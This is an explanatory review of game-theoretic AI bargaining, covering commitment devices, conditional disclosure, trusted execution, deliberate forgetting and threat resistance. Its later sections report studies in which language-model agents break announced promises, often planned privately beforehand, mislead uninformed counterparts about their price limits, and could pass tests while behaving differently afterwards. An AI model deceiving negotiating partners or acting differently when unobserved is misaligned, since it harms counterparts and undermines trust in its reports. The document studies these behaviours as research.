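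The same method can make lopsided outcomes stable. One example is *buyer first*: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold when playing for the buyer and yield when playing for the seller; otherwise hold." Two copies give the buyer the whole $2,000. The seller can't gain by switching, because any other program also gets it zero at best. *Seller first* gives the seller the whole amount instead. By Tennenholtz's general result, any division of the $2,000 can be stable, and so can some very wasteful outcomes. For example, if two copies of a program each hold with probability 0.316, they crash about one time in ten and both companies get roughly nothing on average, yet neither company gains by submitting a different program.

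Each company therefore has to guess which program the other will submit. The table shows the payoffs when each company chooses among three programs: *split*, the one that favours that company, and one that always yields.

| | Seller: *split* | Seller: *seller first* | Seller: always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: *split*** | 1, 1 | −9, −9 | 2, 0 |
| **Buyer: *buyer first*** | −9, −9 | −9, −9 | 2, 0 |
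| **Buyer: always yield** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The result is another game of Chicken, but more combinations of choices end badly for both sides. In the disk-space example, a mismatch only leaves the programmers not sharing, as they would have been anyway. Here a mismatch costs each company $9,000, even if one of them only asked for an equal split.

Kalai and colleagues' construction has the same weakness. When the two plans don't match, each side makes the move that hurts the other most, which in the Friday game is to hold. The researchers suggest in a footnote that players could agree on a default plan, such as the one with the largest total payoff. But every division of the $2,000 has the same total, so the companies would still have to bargain over which division to make the default.

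Oesterheld's method prevents crashes caused by a stray space in a program's code. A program that yields unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the other program's move, will yield to any program that yields to it, however that program is written. But against an opponent that always holds, it crashes 99% of the time and costs its owner about $8,900 on average. A company could avoid these crashes by submitting a program that yields whenever the other side is certain to hold. An opponent that expected this would submit "always hold" and take the $2,000.

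Misreading can also cause crashes. Suppose both agents are ready to yield to any program that will yield, but each wrongly concludes with probability *m* that the other will hold, and so holds itself. Each company then expects $1,000 × (1 − 10*m*²). At 12%, the error rate of the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, this is about $860, less than the $900 it would get without programs. Their test used a different game and models from 2025, and not all the errors would be of this kind. But reading the other's program helps only if the agents misjudge each other less than 10% of the time.

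### Revealing private information on conditions

In these examples both sides know the payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program games to cases where they don't, using the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. If it thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 would refuse, so they go to war if country 2 is in fact strong.

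Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. So a strong country 2 may keep the inspectors out and fight a war that both sides would rather avoid. With *conditional disclosure*, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, country 1 learns nothing.

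This extends a result from *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013), where players can commit conditionally but can't prove private facts. Agreements in that setting must give nobody a reason to lie. For example, a weak country must not gain by claiming to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop this requirement because their players can verify what others disclose. They prove that any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it without revealing their own information.

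In the Friday negotiation, the buyer's agent might open its warehouse records only to a seller's program that uses nothing in them except the stock of spare parts. But the buyer would also have to show its own program, and if that program contains the records, the seller can read them there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an agent can show one without the other. They also propose placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other fully but report only the moves and disclosures that their programs allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

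DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's method so that the programs don't have to be identical. These programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, so an opponent can exploit them slightly. If the programs do this 1% of the time at each step, the opponent gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton regarded all this as an ideal that no human institution or AI system could meet at the time.

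### What happens before the programs are fixed

In Tennenholtz's model, players submit finished programs at the same moment. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) instead divides the process at a time *T*, when both agents first know exactly which program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs exchange demands and state what each agent will do if the talks fail. The agents divide the resource if their demands are compatible, but if they lock in incompatible demands, each carries out its plan for failure.

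Before *T*, an agent can make a commitment, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, or open or close a channel through which it learns of the other agent's commitments. A commitment at this stage may be *partial*, ruling out some programs and letting the agent learn more before it chooses among the rest. For example, an agent could commit never to accept less than half, or hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice.

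Committing in stages doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies players who can restrict themselves to a set of moves but can't sign binding agreements. The outcomes they can reach are almost always inefficient, and committing in stages doesn't add any new ones. DiGiovanni's agents can also use final programs that respond to each other. One of his examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

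DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, because they may commit while they can only guess what the other will do. Each may then choose the best reply to a program that the other never submits. In the table above, a buyer that is sure the seller will yield does well to submit *buyer first*, and a seller that is sure the buyer will yield does well to submit *seller first*. Together, these choices cost each company $9,000. DiGiovanni considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining, though he leaves the full argument to a later post.

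The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents meet at a time. It also leaves out choices by the agents' developers. DiGiovanni doesn't expect weak credibility or private information to change which remedies look most promising, but he doesn't prove this.

### How to check a software commitment

All these results depend on each side knowing that the program it reads is the one that will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes, leaving aside random choices of program, are those of the original game without randomisation. In the Friday negotiation, this means that one company takes everything and the equal split is no longer stable.

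Companies can already show each other an agent's written instructions. DiGiovanni suggests putting norms of impartial bargaining into a model specification that outsiders can audit. But showing instructions doesn't prove that the agent follows them, and in Anthropic's office market, instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. Testing the agent helps only if it can't tell a test from a real negotiation. Otherwise, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, it can behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

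*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions, and on Nvidia's Hopper chips the protection slows a language model by less than 7%. The chip gives an outsider cryptographic proof that particular code is running inside, a process called *remote attestation*. Researchers have broken into such environments, for example by timing a processor's use of its cache, and careful engineering reduces these weaknesses but does not eliminate them.

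If the code is a short rule, such as "never sign above $16,000", the other side can learn nearly everything it needs to know from attestation. If the code is a language model, attestation identifies the model but doesn't show how it will respond to an ultimatum. The owner can also still send a second agent with more authority, unless the first is the only one that can sign.

Smart contracts are already in use too, and they are best at enforcing payments. In the Friday negotiation, the buyer could deposit $10,000, more than a crash would cost it, in a contract that forfeits the money if its agent yields. But the contract has no access to a price agreed by email, so someone has to report the price, and the seller must trust that report. Most smart contracts are also public, so they are poorly suited to private conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention that designs that keep the data private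 might help with conditional disclosure.

The most ambitious idea is to use *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained network. If it worked well enough, one agent could inspect another's network and see how it would bargain. DiGiovanni lists this among the abilities AIs might develop. In 2023, he and Clifton doubted that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. For now, an agent can credibly commit to a price limit, a deposit or a short program. A commitment that depends on a language model's judgment is much harder for the other side to check.

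### Committing to forget

A program can delete an offer from its memory, which people can't do at will. Schlegel and Sun explore what this would allow by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories. An agent can take the pill once, in view of the other side, and can choose to forget things it has yet to learn. It remembers taking the pill but never recovers what it has forgotten.

In Schlegel and Sun's bargaining example, a rug seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 and thinks the rug is worth $2,000 to the seller. Each suspects that the other may be stubborn, so they try to wait each other out, as in Abreu and Gul's model. Suppose the buyer takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting how long he has waited. The seller's persistence no longer affects him, and the seller, who has seen him take the pill, has no reason to hold out. Schlegel and Sun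 construct an equilibrium in which the seller accepts $4,000.

In this example, the pill works like a commitment to $4,000 and has the same limits. Only the buyer has the pill, but if both sides could take it, each might do so and wait for the other to concede, as in the race to commit. And if the seller really is stubborn, the two never agree.

Forgetting can also help a seller that would otherwise use what it learns against its customers. Suppose a shop can sell a customer one item on each of two days. The item is worth the same amount to the customer both days, and the shop considers every amount from $0 to $1 equally likely. A shop that remembers the customer charges $0.30 on the first day and raises the price to $0.60 on the second if the customer bought. Customers who expect this are less willing to buy on the first day, and the shop earns an average of $0.45 over the two days. A shop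 that forgets charges $0.50 both days and earns an average of $0.50 in total.

Schlegel and Sun also apply the idea to war. If generals could inspect each other's weapons, negotiate and then forget the details, neither side could use the information in a surprise attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure addresses the same problem by binding the side that receives the information instead of deleting it afterwards.

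Schlegel and Sun propose running a software agent in a trusted execution environment that deletes its memory after the negotiation. They consider simple uses, such as an email filter that passes on only urgent messages, feasible today. In bargaining, the other side must also be sure that no copy of the memory survives elsewhere. If the buyer's company keeps its own record of the talks and can send a new agent that has read it, the seller has good reason to keep waiting.

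## How can an agent escape another's commitment?

The rug buyer needed a pill to become immune to the seller's persistence. An agent can also avoid learning of a rival's commitment, or let the rival know that it won't give in. If both sides have already committed, one of them may still be able to back out.

### Not receiving the message

A threat works only if it reaches its target. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a kidnapper who can't contact the family and so has no hope of a ransom. A parent's threat also fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it.

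In the Friday game, the seller gains nothing from a commitment that the buyer's agent never hears of, because the buyer's agent still holds one time in ten. A seller that knows the buyer is unreachable therefore has no reason to commit, and the buyer expects $900 instead of the $0 it would get by yielding. Being unreachable only restores the game in which nobody has committed, so it doesn't win the buyer the larger share.

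The seller has to know that the buyer is unreachable. Otherwise the seller commits, counting on $2,000, and the two crash one time in ten. The buyer then loses $900 on average. If it had heard the commitment and yielded, it would have broken even. For this reason, Schelling recommends that soldiers facing a riot avoid eye contact and ignore the jeers, so the crowd can see that no message is getting through. Timing also matters, because being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threat he carries is already binding.

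An agent that receives nothing also misses better offers, and it can't read the other side's program, so it can't use a program like *split*. A narrower restriction avoids some of these problems. Schelling describes tariff negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars, so they can't even consider a threat about some other tariff. Similarly, a purchasing agent with authority over a single order could ignore a threat to delay other orders. A company can also send someone who talks but doesn't listen. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, a post that collects passages from the book, includes his remark that a firm using a debt collector can't hear its debtors' pleas or threats. The other side's best reply is to find another route, such as writing to the company's managers, or to communicate its commitment before the channel closes.

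### Closing the channel until one can commit

DiGiovanni suggests that an AI agent could close its information channel until it is able to commit. Suppose the buyer's agent wants to submit *split*, which yields to an identical program and holds against any other, but can't prove to the seller until Thursday that it has done so. If the seller's agent locks itself into holding on Monday and the buyer's agent finds out, the buyer's agent does best to yield. If the buyer's agent instead closes its channel until Thursday, a seller that locked in on Monday would face *split*, and both companies would lose $9,000, so the seller does better to submit *split* too.

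But the other agent might do the same, as DiGiovanni notes. His earlier post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two agents who both refuse to let the other's demands influence them are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, where each has to guess what the other will do. In the Friday game, holding is the better choice for an agent that puts the chance of the other holding below 10%. If each puts it at 5%, each expects $1,450 from holding and $950 from yielding. Both therefore hold, and each loses $9,000. They calculated correctly from wrong guesses, and with both channels closed neither could find out in time.

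The table shows the choice between listening and committing without listening. An agent that listens yields if it learns that the other has committed, and two listening agents play the mixed equilibrium.

| | Seller listens | Seller closes its channel and holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer listens** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 2 |
| **Buyer closes its channel and holds** | 2, 0 | −9, −9 |

This is again a game of Chicken. An agent expects to gain from closing the channel only if it thinks the other is less than about 11% likely to do the same.

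An agent that looks at the other side's commitment before making its own may be punished for looking, DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. Suppose the seller registers a program on a server that the buyer can consult, and the program holds if the buyer looked before committing but yields otherwise. A buyer that looks gets nothing, one that yields without looking gets $1,000, and one that holds without looking gets $2,000. A buyer that suspects such a clause therefore has reason not to look, and it can't check whether the clause exists without triggering it. This is why DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AI agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. He claims only that agents can have a reason not to learn what they would need to know to avoid a clash, not that clashes are inevitable.

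### Refusing to give in

An agent can also listen to every threat but have a policy of resisting them. Suppose a seller could get $1,000 from an equal split, but is considering locking itself into a higher demand that would bring it $2,000 if the buyer yields and cost it $9,000 if the buyer refuses. Locking in is not worthwhile if the seller thinks the chance of refusal is more than one in 11.

The seller has to believe the refusal before committing. Schelling thought genuine stubbornness might protect a target better than a pose because it is more convincing, but if the seller still isn't convinced, both sides lose. Acting before the other side can make a threat is safer still. He mentions police officers who, before speaking to a driver, write the car's number on a ticket they can't erase, so any threat from the driver comes too late.

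For a policy of refusal to deter threats, the seller must also lose by carrying them out. A bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying is protecting its money, and an owner who ignores its warning will lose the house. A supplier that expects twenty other customers to demand any concession it makes may also protect its money by carrying out its threat. Other suppliers can reduce what a threat costs them to carry out. Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can show on the first few that it is serious. Missing the whole order costs the supplier $9,000, but holding back one box a day might cost it very little, and then a policy of refusal deters it much less.

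Refusing every threat hurts an agent if some threats come anyway. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin proposes giving in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener doesn't gain by threatening. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player offered $4 should accept slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then gets $6 when the offer is accepted, but averages slightly less than the $5 it would have got from an equal split.

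In the Friday game, this means the buyer yields to a locked-in seller slightly less than 10 times in 11. Each encounter with a locked-in seller costs the buyer about $820 on average, compared with $9,000 if it always refused. Suppose every seller would lock in against a buyer known to yield, and deterred sellers accept an equal split. Samin's policy then beats always yielding if it deters more than about 45% of sellers, whereas always refusing has to deter more than 90%.

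This arithmetic depends on the seller taking the buyer's policy into account. A commenter on Samin's post objects that the seller, like the buyer, can adopt a policy that ignores what the other side does. It might expect most buyers to yield to a demand that nothing can change, and commit to one without checking the buyer's policy. Samin would treat such a seller like a stone with "Threat" written on it and apply the same odds, so that agents have less reason to make themselves like stones. But that deters only agents that consider how others will respond before they commit. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about policies of rejecting unfair demands. An agent adopts such a policy to keep its behaviour from depending on the other side's demands, so it can't be confident that those demands will depend on its policy.

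Repeated offers cause another problem. A proposer could open by offering $1 out of $10, which a player following this policy accepts about half the time, and offer an equal split if the player refuses. The proposer would then average about $7. To prevent this, the player has to refuse the second offer too, and will sometimes lose a deal with someone who had an honest reason to improve the terms. Honest disagreement about fairness also causes some deals to fail. A proposer who sincerely believes it deserves $6 will lose one deal in six with a player who thinks $5 is fair.

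### Losing track of the deadline

A last-minute ultimatum works on someone who knows it is the last minute. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) finds that a bargainer who can't tell how far the talks have progressed can gain power from that uncertainty.

In the model, one side makes an offer in each of a fixed number of rounds and the other accepts or rejects it. If the rounds run out, both get nothing. Only two offers are possible. Suppose the buyer makes the offers, and the low offer gives the buyer $1,500 and the seller $500, while the high offer reverses these amounts. A seller that could count the rounds would accept the low offer in the last one, since $500 is better than nothing. The buyer would therefore never make the high offer, and the seller might as well accept the low one at once.

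Suppose the seller can't tell one round from another. Wittbrodt finds three kinds of equilibrium when both sides are patient enough. In one, the seller still accepts the low offer immediately. In another, the buyer makes the high offer from the start because the seller would reject the low one, believing the talks had just begun. In the third, the buyer makes the low offer in every round but the last, and the seller accepts it with some probability. In the last round, the buyer sometimes switches to the high offer to avoid losing the deal.

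In the last round, the seller must accept the low offer just often enough to leave the buyer indifferent between the two offers. The low offer is worth $1,500 to the buyer if accepted, and the high offer is worth a certain $500, so the seller accepts the low offer one time in three. With two rounds and no cost of waiting, the buyer switches to the high offer in the last round 40% of the time, and 27% of negotiations end without a deal. The seller averages $633 instead of $500, while the buyer's average falls from $1,500 to $833. The seller gains $133, but the pair's combined average falls by $533. With more rounds, fewer negotiations fail, but the average deal takes about three rounds.

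This power shrinks when failure is disastrous. If a failed negotiation costs each company $9,000, as on Friday, then by the same calculation the seller accepts the low offer about 90% of the time. The seller gains only $31 on average, and one negotiation in 310 ends in a crash.

This can also apply to bargainers that forget nothing, because Wittbrodt proves that the absent-minded bargainer behaves exactly like one that chooses a single probability of accepting beforehand and uses it in every round. A negotiating committee, for example, may know the date but have a mandate that makes no exception for the final day. A software agent with a fixed rule for accepting offers and no rule about deadlines would be in the same position. But the other side must know about the rule, or it has no reason to concede.

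The buyer can usually undo this power if it can adjust its offer in small steps. In a version where the two sides can divide the money in any proportion and waiting causes some loss, a buyer whose offers depend only on the round offers nothing, and the seller accepts at once. Delay returns only if waiting causes no loss and the buyer can respond to earlier events. Losing track of time is therefore less useful in haggling over a price, which can move by a dollar, than in a dispute over a contract clause that one side either gets or doesn't.

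### Backing out of one's own commitment

When two parties have made conflicting commitments, both can benefit if one of them has a way out. A union that has promised its members a certain wage may be able to accept better benefits instead, if nobody can work out how much those benefits are worth in wages. But as Schelling observes, an employer that sees this way out will take the original promise less seriously.

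In the Friday game, suppose the buyer's agent has locked itself into holding, but a manager can release it if someone reaches her before the deadline. Call the chance of reaching her *e*. If *e* were 1, the commitment would be cheap talk. A seller that holds out gets 2 if the buyer's agent is released and −9 if it isn't, so it expects

2*e* − 9(1 − *e*) = 11*e* − 9.

This is better than yielding, which brings the seller nothing, only when *e* is above 9/11, or about 82%. Below that, the seller yields as if there were no exit. The crash is so bad that even a commitment that would probably give way is enough to make the seller yield.

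If both agents have locked in and each has its own exit, both yield when both exits work. When only one works, the released agent gets 0 and the other gets 2. Each then expects

*e*² + 2*e*(1 − *e*) − 9(1 − *e*)² = 1 − 10(1 − *e*)².

| Chance that an exit works | A free rival that holds out expects | Each agent expects if both have locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −9 | −9 |
| **0.5** | −3.5 | −1.5 |
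| **0.8** | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| **0.9** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An exit that works 80% of the time leads to more crashes than commitments that nobody can undo, because it makes a clash between two committed agents less harmful and so gives both a reason to commit. Against a rival that has locked in, locking in too brings $600 on average and yielding brings nothing. Against a rival that hasn't, locking in still makes the rival yield and brings $2,000 instead of $900. Both therefore lock in, and they crash four times in 100. If neither could undo a commitment, fear of a clash would hold them back, so clashes would be much rarer and the agents would crash only about twice in 100.

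Schelling warns that using an exit can also hurt a negotiator later, because a concession can expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. A negotiator who backs down therefore needs an excuse, ideally a new reading of the original commitment that the other side finds convincing. The other side may supply the excuse itself. For example, if the buyer's agent has promised never to pay more than a certain price for the parts, the seller's agent can suggest charging separately for delivery. This also works on an agent that doesn't want to back down, if the seller's agent can persuade it that its promise never covered delivery.

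An agent might try to keep its exit secret, so that its commitment looks absolute but it can still back out of a clash. Inspecting the program would reveal an exit written into the code, but not a manager who can overrule the agent by phone. If sellers learn that such managers are common, they will take every buyer's commitment less seriously, even when the buyer has no way out.

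## Do language-model agents keep their word, and does talking help?

An agent that has only written "we will hold" can yield a minute later, without the exit it would need if it had locked itself into the demand. Most of what agents write to each other in a negotiation is similarly non-binding, which game theorists call cheap talk. Whether it changes the outcome depends on whether agents do what they announce and whether the other side has any reason to listen.

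### When a free message should matter

A non-binding message can still be worth believing if the sender would want to act on it once the other side believed it. Suppose two agents only need to pick the same delivery day. If one writes "Friday" and the other believes it, both do best to choose Friday. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to stay silent doesn't meet this condition, because the suspect who makes it does better by informing even if the other believes it.

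In the Friday game, "I will hold" passes the test. If the seller's agent believes the message, it yields, and the buyer's agent then gets 2 by holding and only 1 by yielding. The message also passes when the seller's agent sends it. But a buyer's agent that plans to yield still has reason to send it, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the seller's agent yields too. Both agents therefore have reason to write "I will hold" whatever they plan to do, and neither learns anything from reading it.

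Suppose each agent sends one message, "hold" or "yield", at the same moment. If the messages differ, both agents do as they wrote. If they match, the agents ignore them and play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 0.9 to each. An agent does better by writing "hold", whatever the other writes. It gets 0.9 instead of 0 if the other writes "hold", and 2 instead of 0.9 if the other writes "yield". So both always write "hold", and they crash once in 100 plays, the same rate as without messages. Promising to yield doesn't help either. If both agents kept that promise, they would get the equal split, but an agent that expects the other to yield gets more by holding.

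The agents do better if they use their messages to toss a coin, by adding random numbers as the two firms did in Kalai and colleagues' example. Those firms had binding commitments, but the agents don't need them in Chicken, because the loser of the toss expects the winner to hold and would rather get 0 than −9. Each company then expects $1,000 instead of $900, and the agents never crash. But the loser can claim that the toss didn't count and ask for another.

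Both sides also have to pay attention, because if neither reads the other's messages, neither has a reason to write anything true. This outcome is known as *babbling*. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, note that the theory always allows it, but that messages can carry information when the two sides' interests are close enough.

### Promises that someone else wrote

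In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games for three to five players. In Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, each player gains by letting the others pay, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so players want to match each other. In Tragedy of the Commons, players fish in a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. The two games closest to Chicken are the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone suffers unless somebody volunteers, and El Farol Bar, in which going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go.

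Each prompt listed what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and instructed the model to maximise its own payout. The model then chose its actual move. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements, running each prompt five times and taking the most common answer. On average, the model's move differed from its announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

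For comparison, an agent that ignored its own announcement and looked only at what the others had announced would break 66.7% of its promises. Its choice would differ from its assigned announcement half the time in the study's three two-move games and five times out of six in the three six-move games. GPT-5-mini's rate is exactly the same. The results therefore suggest that most of the models gave their announcements little weight, which is different from setting out to deceive.

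Shi and colleagues sort broken promises by who benefits, assuming that everyone else does as announced.

| Class | Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | The agent gains and the group loses nothing | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | The agent gains nothing and the group gains | 27.7% |
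| **Sabotaging** | Neither gains | 19.3% |

A sensible partner would welcome some broken promises. Suppose three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. One says he will catch two fish and the others say four each, which would collapse the lake. If he catches only one, the lake survives and all three are better off, so his broken promise counts as win-win.

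In Chicken, a deviation can be labeled "win-win" even though one side loses. Suppose both Friday agents have announced that they will yield, but the buyer's agent then holds. The buyer gains $1,000 and the seller loses $1,000, so the companies' total stays at $2,000. If that total measures the group's welfare, this is a win-win deviation. If the seller's agent reasons the same way and also holds, they crash.

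The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In 54% of them, the reasoning didn't acknowledge that the model was departing from its announcement, and in half it didn't mention the announcement at all. This acknowledgment was missing from more than half the broken promises of only four of the nine models, most often GPT-5-nano (89%) and GPT-5-mini (85%), although the paper's abstract attributes the lack of stated awareness to most of the models. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the promise without mentioning it. In other cases, the reasoning discussed the promise directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, caught five, and pointed out that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". Qwen3-30B argued in one case that it should keep its promise to catch nothing, and then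 also caught five.

The study's main limitation is that the models didn't write their own promises. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises so that every model would face the same choices, and they argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But an agent that chooses its own words can avoid breaking a promise by promising only what it would do anyway.

### Promises that the models wrote themselves

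A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave the models that choice. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced their moves one after another, and then chose what to do. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. The table shows the percentage of promises broken in the first and last rounds when all five agents ran on the same model.

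| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 90 → 92 | 100 → 21 | 96 → 98 |
| **Public Goods** | 97 → 5 | 100 → 8 | 89 → 90 |
| **Weakest Link** | 57 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 10 |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 86 → 71 | 95 → 41 | 31 → 7 |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 10 → 33 | 60 → 58 | 98 → 70 |
| **El Farol Bar** | 46 → 43 | 39 → 27 | 100 → 99 |

How honest a model is depends on the game. Claude kept every promise in Weakest Link but broke 62% of its promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma over the ten rounds.

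Broken promises can fall steeply without agents cooperating more, because agents may just stop promising to cooperate. In Diner's Dilemma, five players who share the bill get 3 each if all order the cheap dish and 2 each if all order the expensive one. The Claude agents averaged 2 in almost every round, so they kept ordering the expensive dish and stopped promising to order the cheap one. GPT-5.2's agents also stopped promising to cooperate in Public Goods, where they ended up contributing almost nothing. Claude's fall in that game reflects some cooperation, as payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.50. The Llama agents in Diner's Dilemma were more generous than they had promised, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

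The agents usually planned to break their promises in advance. In the settings where they broke the most promises, their private plans included the deviation more than 90% of the time. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would announce, and was later reminded of its plan. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. It planned fewer than 5% of its broken promises there, and in the other cases changed its plan after the announcements.

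Relying on such promises can leave agents worse off, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A volunteer gets 0, and the others get 1 each if at least one player volunteers and −5 each if nobody does. In the first round, nearly all the Llama agents promised to volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 games, so everyone got −5. They broke 98% of their promises. The first round went just as badly for the Claude agents, who broke 60% of theirs. Each agent may have counted on someone else's promise. Over all ten rounds, the average payoff was −0.38 for Llama, −0.73 for GPT-5.2 and −1.39 for Claude, although any agent could have secured 0 by always volunteering.

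If five agents couldn't talk and each volunteered at random with the equilibrium probability, they would also average 0, and nobody would volunteer in about 11% of rounds. Claude's payoffs imply that nobody volunteered in more than a quarter of its rounds. The study had no groups that played without announcements, so it can't show that talking caused the difference.

Mixing models adds another problem because different models treat announcements differently. When one Llama agent played Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, its payoff averaged 0.82 a round, while theirs averaged 2.37. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else, its average fell to 0.23. Shi and colleagues conclude that companies can't assume that agents from different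 developers understand a promise in the same way.

El Farol Bar is closer to Chicken. Going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise, while staying at home pays 0. In groups of their own, the Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home, leaving the bar empty although two of the five could have gone safely. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 a round, and the Llama agents got almost nothing. (The paper's main text describes payoff gaps in this game as minimal, but its full results show several large ones.)

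### Talking makes small models less erratic

Lorè and colleagues had pairs of agents play four two-move games for ten rounds, with and without messages. In the version with messages, each agent sent one sentence before every round, written before it saw the other's. Otherwise, the agents saw only the rules and the results so far. All the agents ran on small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families. The experiment covered 19,200 pairs across six descriptions of the setting, from business to international relations.

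Lorè and colleagues use "stabilizes" to mean that an agent repeats its previous move, so an agent that holds ten times in a row is as stable as one that yields ten times. Agents switched moves between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly more stable with messages and five less so. All five were in settings described as social or team situations.

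One of the games, Snowdrift, is a mild version of Chicken. An agent gets 5 if it holds while the other yields, and 1 if it yields while the other holds. Each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if both hold, which counts as a crash. When the agents could send messages, the share of rounds that ended in a crash fell from 25.2% to 6.4%, and the share in which both yielded rose from 48% to 75%. The average payoff rose from 2.25 to 2.81.

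Much of this improvement comes from the strange behavior of two models without messages. Qwen and Granite agents usually alternated between the two moves, and pairs often did so in step, crashing every other round. These pairs account for about three-quarters of Snowdrift crashes without messages. Qwen agents alternated even in Harmony, where one move is better whatever the other player does, so the habit has little to do with bargaining. For Falcon and Gemma, which alternated much less, messages raised the average Snowdrift payoff by only 0.06 and 0.10.

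It is also doubtful that the agents were responding only to what the messages meant. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text just before the agent's decision and measured how likely it was to switch. The partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few unrelated sentences, such as a remark that the sky is blue, lowered it by 7.4 points. Presenting the same sentences as the partner's message raised it by 8.2 points. So Qwen responded to the content of messages and to who had sent them, but unrelated text also influenced it. For Falcon, the real message and the unrelated sentences had about the same effect.

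### Misleading claims that gain little

Agents also make claims about facts that only they know. Theory gives even less reason to believe these claims, because every seller wants the buyer to think that its costs are high. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with five models that bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal was always possible. The agents exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. The researchers varied whether both agents, one or neither knew the other's limit.

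When only one agent knew both limits, it usually misled the other. In one case, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated each informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness), with 1 for misleading but technically true claims and 2 for keeping quiet without lying. All five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. GPT-5.2 was also one of the bargainers, and no other judge checked its ratings of these agents.

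An informed seller got only 28% to 42% of the gain on average, depending on the model, and an informed buyer 32% to 37%, although economic theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. When both agents knew both limits, they split the gain almost evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with a high demand and the informed one moved towards it. If so, the informed agent's problem resembles that of a negotiator facing someone who can't receive a threat, because the uninformed agent doesn't know how little room the other side has and so isn't held back by it.

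The misleading claims may still have had some effect. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting by GPT-5.2's ratings, and all the agents could send messages, so it isn't clear how the informed side would have done in silence. (Training the agents to earn more made them less honest.)

### How talk can work when promises don't

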